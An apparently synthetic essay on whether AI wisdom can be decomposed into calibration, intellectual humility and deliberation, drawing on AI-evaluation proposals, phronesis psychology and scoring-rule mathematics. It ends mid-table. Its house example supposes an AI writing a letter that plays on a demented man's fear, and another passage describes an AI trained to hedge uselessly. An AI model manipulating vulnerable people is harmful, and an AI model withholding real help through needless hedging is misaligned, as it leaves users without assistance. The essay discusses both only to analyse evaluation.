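# Breaking AI wisdom into calibration, intellectual humility and good deliberation

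## The proposal to replace wisdom with measurable parts

Wisdom, in the ordinary sense, is good judgment about things that matter when no rule or calculation settles what to do. Philosophers have written about it since antiquity, and psychologists have more recently tried to measure it. A newer question is whether AI systems could have it, since people ask them for advice as well as for facts and code. In *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, the computer scientist Md. Jalil Piran (2026) points out that a language model can solve a hard problem correctly and still recommend something the circumstances do not justify, for instance because it overlooked someone the decision affects. "Wise AI" is the loose name for systems that would avoid such failures.

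One complaint about this goal is that it is too vague to pursue. Engineers improve a system by changing it and checking whether it got better, but wisdom is hard to check: people disagree about what it is, advice comes with no answer key, and it is unclear how anyone would tell a system's wisdom apart from its general intelligence. Chris Leong's *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, a prize-winning entry in a 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, reports the worry that wisdom is "too fuzzy to make any progress at all". His other prize-winning entry, *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, concedes much of this. It accepts that the concept is contested and that confirming advice was wise usually takes many different situations and a long time. The narrower term "good judgement" also has competing definitions. *Collection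 of definitions of “good judgement”* lists several, three of them from 2020 alone. One splits judgement into forming good models of the world and using them to decide well, another defines it as the ability to reach calibrated conclusions, and another covers whatever mental processes tend to lead to good decisions.

Leong's answer is to keep using a loose definition, since early exploratory work does not need a precise one. The decomposition reply is to replace wisdom as the target with narrower qualities that people can define and score. Three natural candidates are calibration, intellectual humility and good deliberation.

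Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they turn out to be right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Intellectual humility means recognising the limits of one's knowledge and acting accordingly, for example by asking a question or handing the matter to someone better placed. Deliberation is weighing reasons and options before deciding.

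The house case, an invented example, shows what each part would look like in practice. An 81-year-old man with early dementia wants to stay in his own house. His daughter is exhausted, and a buyer has made an offer on the house that expires on Friday. She asks an AI system only for a letter that will persuade her father to sell. If a calibrated system told her that he had an 80% chance of needing full-time care within three years, four in five of the predictions it made at 80% would come true. A humble system would notice that it had heard only her side. A system that deliberated well would consider paid carers, or asking the buyer for another fortnight, before it wrote anything.

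### Forethought's epistemic virtue evals

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, offers a fairly pure version of the decomposition reply. Its *Design Sketches*, written by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob and Oly Sourbut and published on 25 December 2025, describe five technologies that might help people work out what to trust. One is a suite of "epistemic virtue evals", standard tests of whether an AI system has the habits that make a source of information worth trusting. The piece is about trust rather than wisdom, but it follows the method the reply recommends. It proposes naming the good qualities, testing each one separately, and publishing the scores on leaderboards that a journalist could read.

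The proposed qualities are calibration, clarity, precision, freedom from bias, freedom from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and freedom from manipulation. To test for bias, evaluators would use "flip tests", which present the same scenario twice, changing only which company, ideology or client holds a given position, and measure whether the answers lean towards the system's own maker. The test for sycophancy would change the user's apparent opinion instead. For calibration, evaluators would apply proper scoring rules, which are formulas that reward a forecaster most for reporting its honest probability, across many subjects and degrees of ambiguity. Answers would lose marks for clarity if hedging hid what they committed to. The most elaborate test is for precision. Software would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the answer and check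 each against sources. The proposal also includes a test of thoroughness, which would reward wide coverage when a user is searching and a short balanced selection when the user wants a summary.

Avoiding manipulation is on the list of virtues, but none of the suggested tests measures it directly. The suggestions are only examples, and Forethought also sketches a tool that would flag manipulative rhetoric in text, so a test is conceivable. But *epistemic-bench*, a small open benchmark with nearly the same list, has no measure for manipulation either, though one of its seven measures checks whether loaded wording changes a verdict. In the house case, where someone wants help changing the mind of a man with dementia, avoiding manipulation is the quality one would most want to check.

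The benchmark also illustrates how much its designers must decide before they can score a virtue. In its precision test, a claim earns one point if it is verifiably true, half a point if it is true but ambiguously worded, zero if its truth cannot be established, and minus one if a reader could take it as false. Its clarity test counts vague words but exempts probability words such as "probably". Without that exemption, a system that expressed its uncertainty honestly would lose marks for clarity, so the designers had to notice the conflict between the two virtues and decide which should take priority.

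Forethought's main reason for breaking wisdom into measurable parts is a maxim, "In AI, you get what you can measure." Developers who want a more trustworthy system need something to train towards. Forethought adds that companies may otherwise optimise for engagement, and that published rankings would let users choose better systems, though it doubts that most people would ever look at one. Its earlier essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), argues that a good benchmark can inspire work for a long time as people try to beat it, and that without a feedback signal for the hard-to-measure goals, people might be able to use AI's full abilities only on the easily measured ones. For example, it is easier to measure whether a system has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true.

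That argument supports measuring more things, but it also weakens the proposal to break wisdom into measurable parts, because the parts that are measured can crowd out those that aren't. If there is a test for calibration but none for sensitivity to an old man's wishes, developers will improve calibration instead.

Forethought says that a "true" eval capturing everything it was after would be a high bar, but that an eval can be useful without meeting it. It compares a rough test with having evals for other properties of AI systems and none for these, and by that comparison a rough test probably does help. Forethought also suggests changing the tests from time to time, because measures become less reliable once they become targets (Goodhart's law), and changing them would slow this.

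### Wisdom as a way of handling intractable problems

Forethought began with what could be tested, while Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, began with the purpose of wisdom. They argue that wisdom is for intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot settle. Nobody would need it in a textbook world, where every problem has a correct answer and the necessary information is available.

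A problem can be hard because of its goals. Two values may be incommensurable, with no common scale to measure both, or a choice may be transformative, so that its outcome changes the preferences one would use to judge it. In other problems, nobody can assign the probabilities, because the possible outcomes may be impossible to list ("radical uncertainty"), small differences at the start may grow into large ones (chaos), the process may be changing over time, or the situation may lie far outside past experience. Some problems also have a best answer that would take an infeasible amount of computation to find. The house case has at least two of these features, because a wish to stay at home and a carer's health have no obvious common unit, and dementia changes over time.

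On this account, people cope by using two layers of strategy. Object-level strategies produce candidate answers and include heuristics (rules of thumb), stories about how a situation came about and where it is going, and formal tools such as risk scores. There are many of these strategies, and they conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sound advice. So people also need metacognitive strategies to seek the inputs that object-level strategies need, choose between strategies that disagree, and check that the result is not absurd. Johnson and colleagues name six skills for doing this. The last column below roughly matches these skills with the three targets, a comparison that their article does not make.

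| Skill | What it involves | Nearest target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intellectual humility | Awareness of what one does and does not know | Intellectual humility; calibration captures some of it |
| Epistemic deference | Willingness to defer to others' expertise | Intellectual humility |
| Scenario flexibility | Considering the different ways a situation could unfold | Deliberation |
| Perspective seeking | Drawing on several perspectives | Deliberation |
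| Viewpoint balancing | Recognising and integrating conflicting interests | Deliberation, in part |
| Context adaptability | Spotting what makes a situation like or unlike others | None |

Their example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows a patient's history better than she does. She shows humility in seeing that she does not understand the symptoms, and perspective seeking in asking him. Before deferring, she shows context adaptability by considering whether something unusual about this patient makes her colleague's knowledge less relevant. Without that step, she would simply defer to whoever she asked last. Context adaptability has no counterpart among the three targets, but it makes her use of the other skills appropriate.

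Johnson and colleagues also explain why calibration gets so much attention. Most existing benchmarks of metacognition test confidence judgments because the methods are mature, with uses even in research on nonhuman animals, and can separate how well a subject does a task from how well it judges its own performance. But these tests cover narrow domains, often with well-defined laboratory tasks, and do not yet capture the richness of everyday intractable problems.

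They concede that metacognition is central to wisdom but does not exhaust it, since most models of wisdom also treat concern for others and the common good as central. They suggest that metacognition could still lead to such concern, because looking after the common good may be the best policy even for self-interested people when they deal with each other repeatedly or have reputations to protect. They also cite evidence that people with wise metacognition care more about the common good. It is not clear how far this carries over to AI, since humans grow up depending on one another, while an AI system may answer a stranger's question only once. An AI could presumably balance viewpoints skilfully in the service of whoever was asking. They hope that wise AI would share these qualities, but present this as speculation.

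### A plan that forgets its purpose

Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the Forethought proposal, had earlier worked with a definition of wisdom that doesn't divide it into parts. The organisers of the 2024 essay competition, which he coordinated, took wisdom to be something like thinking or planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. This defines wisdom by its result, unlike the set of skills that Johnson and colleagues describe. The organisers' example of something smart but unwise is a plan in which each clever step follows well from the one before, but the plan as a whole drifts from its purpose and ends up working against the original goal.

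An examiner who graded that plan step by step would give it high marks. The error is in how the whole plan relates to its purpose, so a measure would have to assess that relation to detect the error.

*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, another of the competition's prize-winners, rejects the definition. It argues that avoiding large errors is just good thinking, and that what distinguishes wisdom is intuition, a quick, sound appraisal drawn from long experience. It compares wisdom to the network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that gives a near-instant sense of the strong moves, while a separate search works through the possible continuations. Because intuitions are easy to report and hard to justify, the essay recommends building AI systems that reason carefully and in ways people can check, and leaving wise judgments to people for now. If this is right, a test of deliberation mostly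 measures the equivalent of AlphaGo's search, which may be worth measuring but is not wisdom. In practice the recommendation is close to the decomposition reply, though the essay rejects that reply's premise.

### How much the reply claims

People who recommend the parts can mean three different things. The replacement claim is that wisdom consists entirely of the parts, so a system that has them needs nothing more to be wise. The proxy claim is that the parts track wisdom, so a system that scores better on them will usually be wiser. The floor claim is that the parts are worth having whether or not they add up to wisdom.

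Piran distinguishes two kinds of measurement, which helps to separate replacing wisdom with its parts from using those parts as a proxy for it. The components of a profile may constitute the thing being measured, as rent, food and fuel make up the cost of living, or they may be signs of a single underlying trait, as a cough and a temperature are signs of flu. Signs of one trait should tend to rise and fall together, but constituents need not. Fuel can get cheaper while rent goes up, and the cost of living is no less real. Piran treats his own nine components as constituents. He adds that calibrated uncertainty alone does not establish that a recommendation respects its constraints or takes account of the people it affects, and he leaves open whether his profile predicts good decisions beyond what general capability already predicts.

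The claims therefore need different evidence. A single clear case of a system that has all the parts but judges badly would refute the replacement claim. The proxy claim can hold despite such cases, but it needs a correlation between the scores and good judgement that persists once developers start training on the scores. The floor claim needs only that each part does some good and that pursuing it does not damage something more valuable. Johnson and colleagues reject the replacement claim, at least for metacognition. Forethought mostly makes the floor claim, though its hope of keeping the scores close to virtue is partly a proxy claim. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours comes closer to the replacement claim in *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it*, where he defines judgement as the ability to "weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions". He prefers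 this narrow definition because it separates judgement from other mental traits, but it doesn't mention focusing on the right questions, which comes first in his list of what people with good judgement can do.

### What can go missing

Breaking judgment into parts can lose something in at least three ways. The simplest is leaving a part off the list. In the house case, a system might give honest odds about the father's decline, admit that it knows only the daughter's side, compare several openings for the letter, and then write a very effective letter that plays on his fear of falling. It would do well on calibration, intellectual humility and deliberation without ever considering whether to write a letter designed to work on a man whose illness may leave him unable to weigh it. This kind of loss defeats the replacement claim, but it is the easiest to repair, since one can add the missing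 part and test for it.

Adding more parts does not help if what is missing is a way to combine them. Cotton-Barratt's earlier attempt to break down judgement, *Good judgement and its components* (2020), shows this problem. It divides judgement into understanding of the world, which includes calibrated estimates, and heuristics. He then describes someone deciding whether to publish a catchy advert that contains a minor inaccuracy. That person has to weigh the rule against lying, the rule in favour of snappy adverts, a gut prediction, a spreadsheet, a partner's advice and a marketer's advice. Each has something legitimate to contribute, but he says that deciding how much weight to give each one is itself a judgement, which people usually make implicitly. The decomposition therefore still depends on a judgement it has not broken down. Leong, in notes he calls "hot-takes", raises a related worry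 that principles that are each wise within their own system can make an unwise mixture. Warren Buffett may be a good guide to getting rich and the Dalai Lama to spiritual growth, but someone who follows half of each one's advice may get neither.

The remaining danger is that developers distort a part by optimising for it. Training that rewards a system for admitting ignorance could produce one that tells the daughter it cannot be sure, that every family is different, and that she should speak to a doctor and a solicitor. All of that is true, but it doesn't help her on Thursday night. If a part is missing, or the parts are not combined, the floor claim still holds because honest odds are still useful. Distortion threatens even that claim, because the system has not learned humility.

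## How practical wisdom has been taken apart in people

People have long asked whether human wisdom is more than its parts, and psychologists now have some data on the question. Much of their work starts from Aristotle, who distinguished practical wisdom (phronesis), which concerns what to do, from theoretical wisdom, which concerns unchanging things. He also distinguished it from cleverness, the skill of reaching whatever goal one has. Practical wisdom also includes the ability to decide what to do when moral virtues such as honesty and kindness conflict. Aristotle wrote little about how this works, so modern writers have had to develop their own explanations.

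The Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues at the University of Birmingham has developed the most detailed version, which Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021) set out in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*. It gives practical wisdom four functions. For example, a doctor might suspect that a close colleague is coming to work drunk, and have to choose between reporting him at once and speaking to him privately first. Moral perception is noticing that this is a moral matter and which virtues it calls for. Regulation of emotion is bringing her feelings into line with her reasons, which is different from suppressing them. The "blueprint" is her picture of the good life, which here includes the kind of doctor and friend she wants to be. Adjudication is weighing conflicting virtues, and it may end by combining them or putting one on hold. The Jubilee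 group also expects practical wisdom to lead people to act, whereas *Does Practical Wisdom Solve the Moral Knowledge-Action Gap?* objects that for Aristotle it ends in a decision.

Psychologists who did not start from Aristotle broke wisdom down differently. The Berlin model, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, treats wisdom as expert knowledge about how to live and scores it on five criteria. Robert Sternberg's balance theory describes wisdom as applying tacit knowledge, guided by values, to balance one's own interests, other people's and those of the wider setting for the common good. Igor Grossmann and colleagues published the Common Wisdom Model in 2020, after a task force of wisdom researchers had looked for a consensus. It has two parts. The first, perspectival metacognition, largely overlaps with the six skills that Johnson and colleagues want for AI. The second, moral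 aspirations, consists of a sense of shared humanity and a concern to balance one's own interests with other people's.

| What the part does | Aristotelian model | Berlin model | Balance theory | Common Wisdom Model | Covered by the three targets? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notices what matters in a situation | Moral perception | Seeing problems in the context of a whole life | Adapting to context | Perspectival metacognition, in part | No |
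| Weighs values or interests that conflict | Adjudication | Tolerance of different values | Balancing interests | Perspectival metacognition | Partly, by deliberation |
| Supplies something worth aiming at | Picture of the good life | None | The common good | Moral aspirations | No |
| Fits emotions to the situation | Regulation of emotion | None | None | No separate part | No |
| Supplies knowledge of life | No separate part | Factual and procedural knowledge | Tacit knowledge | No separate part | No |
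| Handles uncertainty | No separate part | Recognising and managing uncertainty | No separate part | Perspectival metacognition | Yes, by calibration and intellectual humility |

The rows are approximate because each author divides the subject differently, but calibration, intellectual humility and good deliberation cover only two of the six, and only one of the four Aristotelian functions. Someone defending the three targets could reply that they leave out what the experts cannot agree on. The Common Wisdom Model appeared alongside nine critical commentaries, and according to Kristjánsson and colleagues, the main complaints were that it neglected emotion and was vague about morality. Its authors also disagreed with each other. One wanted to add compassionate love, and another doubted that wisdom needs a moral grounding. This disagreement may be a good reason to measure other things first,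 but it does not make emotion and moral aims unimportant.

### Ten components where the theory expected four

The four functions described in theory may not be four separate abilities in people. To test this, McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson (2025) wrote 189 questions for *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?* and gave them to 1,998 British adults who matched the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Some questions had right answers. In one, a friend admits to cheating in an important exam and asks you to keep it secret, and you pick the two most relevant virtues out of four. For other questions, people rated themselves on statements about how carefully they gather facts, or how bad they would feel after harming a colleague's reputation.

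The researchers then ran an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together across people. If people who are good at noticing when honesty is at stake are also good at noticing when integrity is, the analysis groups the two as one ability. It extracted 17 factors, and the researchers kept the ten whose questions were consistent enough (a Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of consistency, above 0.7). These ten factors contain 107 questions and make up the Short Phronesis Measure, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. The number ten therefore depends partly on the cutoff the researchers chose, but the ten-part structure fit well in two new samples, of 997 people in the UK and 988 in the US.

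The data did not support the theory's grouping of the ten components into four functions under one overall factor. When the researchers fitted this model to the UK sample, the software failed to reach a solution after 2,436 iterations, and a looser version failed after 3,749. The US model did not fully converge either. A model that never converges gives no reliable estimates, so this result is weaker than a finding that the grouping is wrong. An earlier Jubilee Centre study, with a longer questionnaire and an unrepresentative sample, had supported four components under one factor.

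Some links between components also look weaker than an Aristotelian would expect. Skill at identifying virtues had almost no relation to moral deliberation, with a covariance of 0.005 in the UK and 0.033 in the US, on a scale where a factor's covariance with itself is 1. Regulating one's emotions was nearly unrelated to almost every other component, including feeling bad about doing wrong, even though both belong to the same function in the theory.

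McLoughlin and colleagues therefore turned to network analysis, which maps which components go together once the others are held constant, without assuming that one hidden trait causes all the scores. The method shrinks the weakest links to zero. A component's "strength" is the sum of the sizes of its links.

| Function in the theory | Component in the data | Type of question | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
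| Moral perception | Identifying the virtues at stake | Right or wrong | 0.35 |
| | Recognising when a choice affects one's character | Right or wrong | 0.57 |
| | Recognising when it does not | Right or wrong | 0.67 |
| Emotion | Regulating emotions | Self-rating | 0.35 |
| | Feeling good about doing right | Self-rating | 0.68 |
| | Feeling bad about doing wrong | Self-rating | 1.01 |
| Picture of the good life | Moral self-relevance | Self-rating | 1.21 |
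| | Aspired moral identity | Self-rating | 1.16 |
| Adjudication | Moral deliberation | Self-rating | 0.89 |
| | Moral integration | Self-rating | 0.83 |

The two most central components are about identity. Moral self-relevance is how much morality matters to a person's sense of who they are, and aspired moral identity is how far they picture their best moral self and work towards it. Deliberation and integration, which ought to coordinate the other components, are less central than both of these and than feeling bad about doing wrong. All the answers were collected at one time, so the links between components cannot show that identity drives the rest.

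On this evidence, good deliberation is a moderately important part of practical wisdom and perception a marginal one, but the third column shows a reason for caution. Only the perception components were measured with questions that have right answers. The other seven were self-rated, and people who rate themselves generously on one scale probably do so on others, so these components may be central partly because they share a method. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest instead that perception matters most while young people are learning what counts as a moral matter and becomes less important later. They could not check this because all their participants were adults.

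In *Can we measure practical wisdom?* (2020), Jason Swartwood argued that the wisdom scales of the time did not measure what philosophers mean by practical wisdom, which he defined as a grasp of what one ought to do, all things considered, in a particular situation. Much the same objection applies to the Short Phronesis Measure. Its first draft had 22 dilemmas in which people chose how far to favour each of two considerations, and the researchers tried three ways of scoring them, one of which counted the exact midpoint as correct. The two adjudication components that remained are self-reported habits of reflecting carefully and keeping every consideration in view, and a person can report both and still decide badly.

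### What the measure predicts

Aristotle thought practical wisdom was central to a flourishing life, so one test is whether people who score well on it flourish. Two months after the first survey, 295 of the British participants filled in the questionnaires again. Together, the ten components measured in the first survey predicted five of the six aspects of wellbeing in the second. They accounted for 11.5% of the differences between people in physical health, 16.5% in emotional health and 34.1% in character strengths. The exception was financial security, where they accounted for 6.2%, just short of statistical significance.

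These numbers are respectable, but they make the measure look a little better than it is. Like the measure, the wellbeing scale is a self-report, and the questions in its character-strengths section are similar to the measure's own. People who were doing well in the first round were also likely to be doing well two months later, so an analysis that accounts for their starting point is more informative. McLoughlin and colleagues report one only for emotional health. Earlier emotional health explained 47% of the later differences, and adding the ten components raised this to 51%.

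Their main result is an average gain of 13.7 percentage points in the variation explained, compared with what people's Moral Foundations scores explain alone. Those scores come from a questionnaire that sorts moral intuitions into care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The gain averages about 8 points across six aspects of wellbeing, ranging from 1 to 18, and about 20 points for moral disengagement, the readiness to find excuses for wrongdoing. One component, feeling bad about doing wrong, probably accounts for most of the gain for moral disengagement. It correlates with the various kinds of excuse at between −0.31 and −0.56, and no other component correlates nearly as strongly.

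None of this tests the whole against its parts. Every prediction in the study has the form

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀x₁₀

where y is the outcome, the x's are a person's ten component scores and the b's are weights fitted to the data. Each component adds its own amount whatever the others are. The study has no overall practical-wisdom score to set beside the ten. So the 13.7 points show that these ten scores carry information that Moral Foundations scores lack, and a person who thought practical wisdom was just a name for the ten could accept that result without any discomfort.

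### The case that practical wisdom does not exist

In *Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom* (2021), the philosopher Christian Miller raised several worries about the standard Aristotelian model and ended by entertaining eliminativism, the view that there is no such trait as practical wisdom. An eliminativist would appeal to a distinct trait for each job that practical wisdom is supposed to do. Miller's *Challenges Facing the Appeal to Practical Wisdom in Medicine and Beyond* (2025) presents its challenges as a guide to the problem and does not try to resolve them.

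Miller's arbitrariness challenge is that the lists of functions differ without good reason. He cites more than a dozen philosophers who give practical wisdom different functions, and there are other examples. *Intelligence and Moral Development*, a review article, describes a framework of "moral intelligence" with five competences: a moral compass, commitment, sensitivity, problem solving and resoluteness. Resoluteness has no clear counterpart among the four Aristotelian functions. Miller's unity challenge is that there is no clear reason for a single trait to have such different functions. Noticing that a colleague is in trouble, staying calm about it and weighing loyalty against patient safety do not look like one ability, and the near-zero links in the British and American data give him some support.

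The psychologist Dan Lapsley reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks psychology already has well-studied constructs for each function of practical wisdom, such as metacognition for adjudication and moral identity for the picture of the good life. He also thinks people who use the Aristotelian vocabulary ignore decades of research on these constructs. He has compared practical wisdom to the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light.

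Eliminativism is the view of human wisdom most favorable to the replacement claim. If no trait underlies the separate abilities, a set of separate tests is the right kind of measurement. But Miller's proposal calls for a trait for every function, including perception and the choice of aims, so the three targets would still be too few. His arbitrariness challenge also applies to lists of targets for AI. Forethought's list includes clarity and freedom from sycophancy, Johnson and colleagues' includes deference and adaptability to context, and both need a justification for dividing the subject as they do.

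Replacing one virtue with several also raises the problem of what to do when they disagree. The psychologist Robert McGrath has suggested that three ordinary character strengths, prudence, judgement and perspective, could together do everything the Jubilee group assigns to practical wisdom. Kristjánsson and colleagues ask which of the three decides when they conflict, and how they coordinate if they work like a jazz group, with no conductor.

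### Three ways of defending the whole

Kristjánsson himself has since stopped comparing practical wisdom to a conductor. *Practical wisdom in medicine* (Kaldjian, Kristjánsson and McLoughlin, 2026) no longer describes it as standing above the virtues and directing them, and instead compares it to the interplay between the instruments of an orchestra. This fits the network results better, but it makes the objection to McGrath harder to make, because the Jubilee group now also has to explain how the virtues work together.

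They reply to the arbitrariness challenge that the lists differ mostly in wording. Anyone facing a moral quandary has to understand it, be calm enough to think, have some idea of what to aim for and weigh the considerations. They believe that most or all of the functions on Miller's lists fit under these four headings. Kaldjian's own earlier model had five functions and treated emotion regulation as a companion to practical wisdom instead of a part of it. They regard such differences as minor, since a capacity that practical wisdom requires has to be measured either way.

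On unity, they point out that other virtues are made of several capacities too. Compassion involves recognising suffering, understanding the sufferer, tolerating one's own discomfort and wanting to help, yet few people conclude that compassion does not exist. They compare practical wisdom to playing the violin, where both hands, the ear, musical feeling and interpretation have to work at once, and a player can be strong in every technique and still lack musicality. The violin replaced an older comparison with the decathlon, which they now think is weaker because its ten events come one after another and some people in the sport see them as an arbitrary bundle.

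Kaldjian and colleagues admit that analogies settle little. They write that treating practical wisdom as one virtue will not work unless it predicts outcomes "synergistically over and above the individual ingredients", which only empirical research can show. They cite the 2025 study as support. That study shows that many of the components are linked, which is evidence against ten wholly unrelated skills. It does not show that the whole predicts more than the ingredients, because the equation above did not include the whole as a predictor. Kaldjian and colleagues also write that the model with an overall factor "did not fit the data", when it had failed to converge.

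Kaldjian and colleagues say that a component changes its character depending on the others. Someone with a very strong aspired moral identity who rarely stops to check the facts may become a zealot, in whom that identity does harm even though it is helpful in other people. (The 2025 study found a small positive correlation, 0.16, between aspired moral identity and narcissism, which fits the worry.) The missing test is for statistical interactions of this kind. Researchers could add terms such as b₁₂x₁x₂, which multiply two components together, to the equation and see whether its predictions improved. Ten components make 45 such pairs, and the answers the researchers already have would allow a first attempt.

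If the interactions between the parts matter, the replacement claim would be wrong in its simplest form, where each part has its own score and a higher score is always better. If they don't, Miller would have the stronger argument, and "practical wisdom" would be a convenient label for a collection of parts.

Some evidence suggests a different kind of whole, a single general factor shared by many traits. McLoughlin and colleagues cite a study by Feraco and colleagues that found such a factor behind the 24 character strengths positive psychologists measure. Several individual strengths predicted nothing about life satisfaction or mental health beyond what the general factor predicted. *Using the VIA Classification to Advance a Psychological Science of Virtue* compares practical wisdom to the general factor in intelligence, and calls the idea potentially defensible though not how psychologists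 normally classify traits. A general factor would support the proxy claim, because scores on a few parts would then indicate the rest. It would give less support to the replacement claim, and it may partly reflect some people's tendency to rate themselves highly on everything.

The Aretai Center on Virtues in Genoa has a different model from the Jubilee group's. In *Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Key to Moral Decision-Making*, Vaccarezza, Croce and Kristjánsson compare the two and concede that the Jubilee model is more exposed to eliminativism, because it assembles practical wisdom out of constructs that psychology already has. The Aretai group holds that practical wisdom is the only virtue and identifies it with ethical expertise. On this view, what people call courage or honesty is that expertise applied in a particular area. The various functions are then sub-skills of a single expertise,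 which answers the unity challenge, and its components are not arbitrary because expertise is a familiar construct. Miller had also worried that if practical wisdom does so much, nothing is left for the other virtues to do, and the Aretai group accepts that conclusion.

The factor analysis did not find a single factor, though it measured something other than expertise, and McLoughlin and colleagues add that aspired moral identity is hard to see as a skill. Stichter (2023), who also treats virtue as a skill, suggests that the reflection wisdom requires may be too varied for one skill and may come from several related ones. If the Aretai group is right, separate tests of honesty, humility or calibration each measure one way that expertise shows itself. The tests could be a useful proxy for that expertise, but training a system on them one at a time would develop the separate abilities without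 developing the expertise as a whole.

The last defence starts from an objection to the Aretai model. John Hacker-Wright and others have argued against comparing practical wisdom with expertise, because skills serve whatever ends people have, whereas practical wisdom seems to require a correct idea of which ends are worthwhile. Aristotelians who follow Thomas Aquinas can use this to explain why practical wisdom is one trait with several functions. Some of its parts are components it needs in order to work, and others are things a person can do because they have it. Its purpose, to pursue what is good because it is good, makes it one trait. On this view, a statistical test of ten scores could not show that practical wisdom is a mere collection, because its unity does not depend on how the scores vary together. The view also rules out the replacement claim for any list that leaves out the choice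 of ends. A system that met all three targets while serving a bad purpose would have only what Aristotle called cleverness.

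## Calibration and what it leaves out

Calibration is the easiest of the three targets to score, because events eventually show how often a forecaster was right. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients on a hospital ward will fall this month, and three advisers each give every patient a probability of falling. Adviser A says 20% for everyone. Adviser B says 60% for 30 patients, and 18 of them fall. B says about 3% for the other 70, and 2 of them fall. Adviser C picks out the same 30 patients but is overconfident, and says 90% for them and 0% for everyone else.

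A popular measure of calibration in machine learning is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator groups forecasts of similar size into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and how often the event happened, and averages the gaps, giving bigger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (share of forecasts in the bin) × |average forecast − observed frequency|

When the forecaster is a language model, the "event" is usually that the model's own answer is correct. On the ward, A and B both get a perfect 0, and C gets 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.03, or about 0.11.

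ECE does not separate A from B, although only B helps a nurse decide whom to watch. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) start from a 1998 theorem by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still guarantee calibrated rain forecasts in the long run. One way is to find two neighbouring forecasts in the past record, say 40% and 41%, where it has rained more often than the lower one predicted and less often than the higher one predicted. The forecaster then picks between them at random, with odds set so that the expected harm to one forecast's record balances the expected improvement to the other's, whether or not it rains. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration alone is the wrong test of expertise and that the Brier score is a better one.

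### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened, counting a fall as 1 and no fall as 0. Lower is better. Adviser A's score is (20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.2²) / 100 = 0.16. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error with the gaps squared, so despite the name, a lower number is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between how often the event happens in each of the forecaster's groups and how often it happens overall. It is higher when the forecaster sorts people into groups whose rates differ more. Uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus that rate, here 0.2 × 0.8, and no adviser can change it.

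| | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.091 | 0.119 |

C is the only badly calibrated adviser but still beats A, because C, unlike A, knows something about the patients. C's fault is also much easier to fix. Anyone who checked C's record could read "90%" as 60% and "0%" as 3%, and would then have B's forecasts. Foster and Hart prove that this also works without hindsight. If one replaces each forecast with how often the event happened the previous times the forecaster gave that number, the Brier score falls, in the long run, by at least the calibration error. Recalibration wouldn't help A, who would have to learn something about falls.

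### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. Someone who believes p and reports q has an expected score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is smallest when q = p. The log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is strictly proper as well.

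Some natural-looking measures reward people for misreporting their beliefs. If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.6 − 0.2q for a forecast of q, and so does best by claiming 100%. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives a stranger example, in which someone will draw one ball at random from an urn holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 is off by 4/3 in total whichever ball comes out, while a person who gives every colour a probability of zero is off by only 1. Plain distance therefore favours the second person, whose beliefs make no sense because one of the three balls must be drawn.

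ECE is not proper either, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. B could ignore everything B knows, predict 20% for every patient, and still get a perfect ECE of 0. On a new ward with the same mix of patients, A's ECE could never be larger than B's, because errors in B's two groups can cancel out in A's single group but can't add up to more. A developer who trained a system on ECE alone would therefore reward it for discarding information. This matters for the decomposition reply because "train for calibration" could mean training on ECE or on a proper score.

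### One score, many decisions

Even a proper score can mislead someone who has a particular decision to make. In Levinstein's example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She loses 1 if she takes it and it rains, 2 if she takes it and it stays dry, 4 if she leaves it and it rains, and nothing if she leaves it and it stays dry. She should therefore take it if the chance of rain is above 40%, so it only matters which side of 40% her forecast is on.

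Every yes-or-no decision of this kind has a threshold, c. On a common scale, a needless precaution costs c and a missed one costs 1 − c. A threshold of 1% therefore means that missing a fall is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary precaution, which might be right for non-slip socks. A threshold of 70% might suit a move to a closely supervised ward that patients hate. This is what the ward would lose in total by following each adviser:

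| Threshold | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C |
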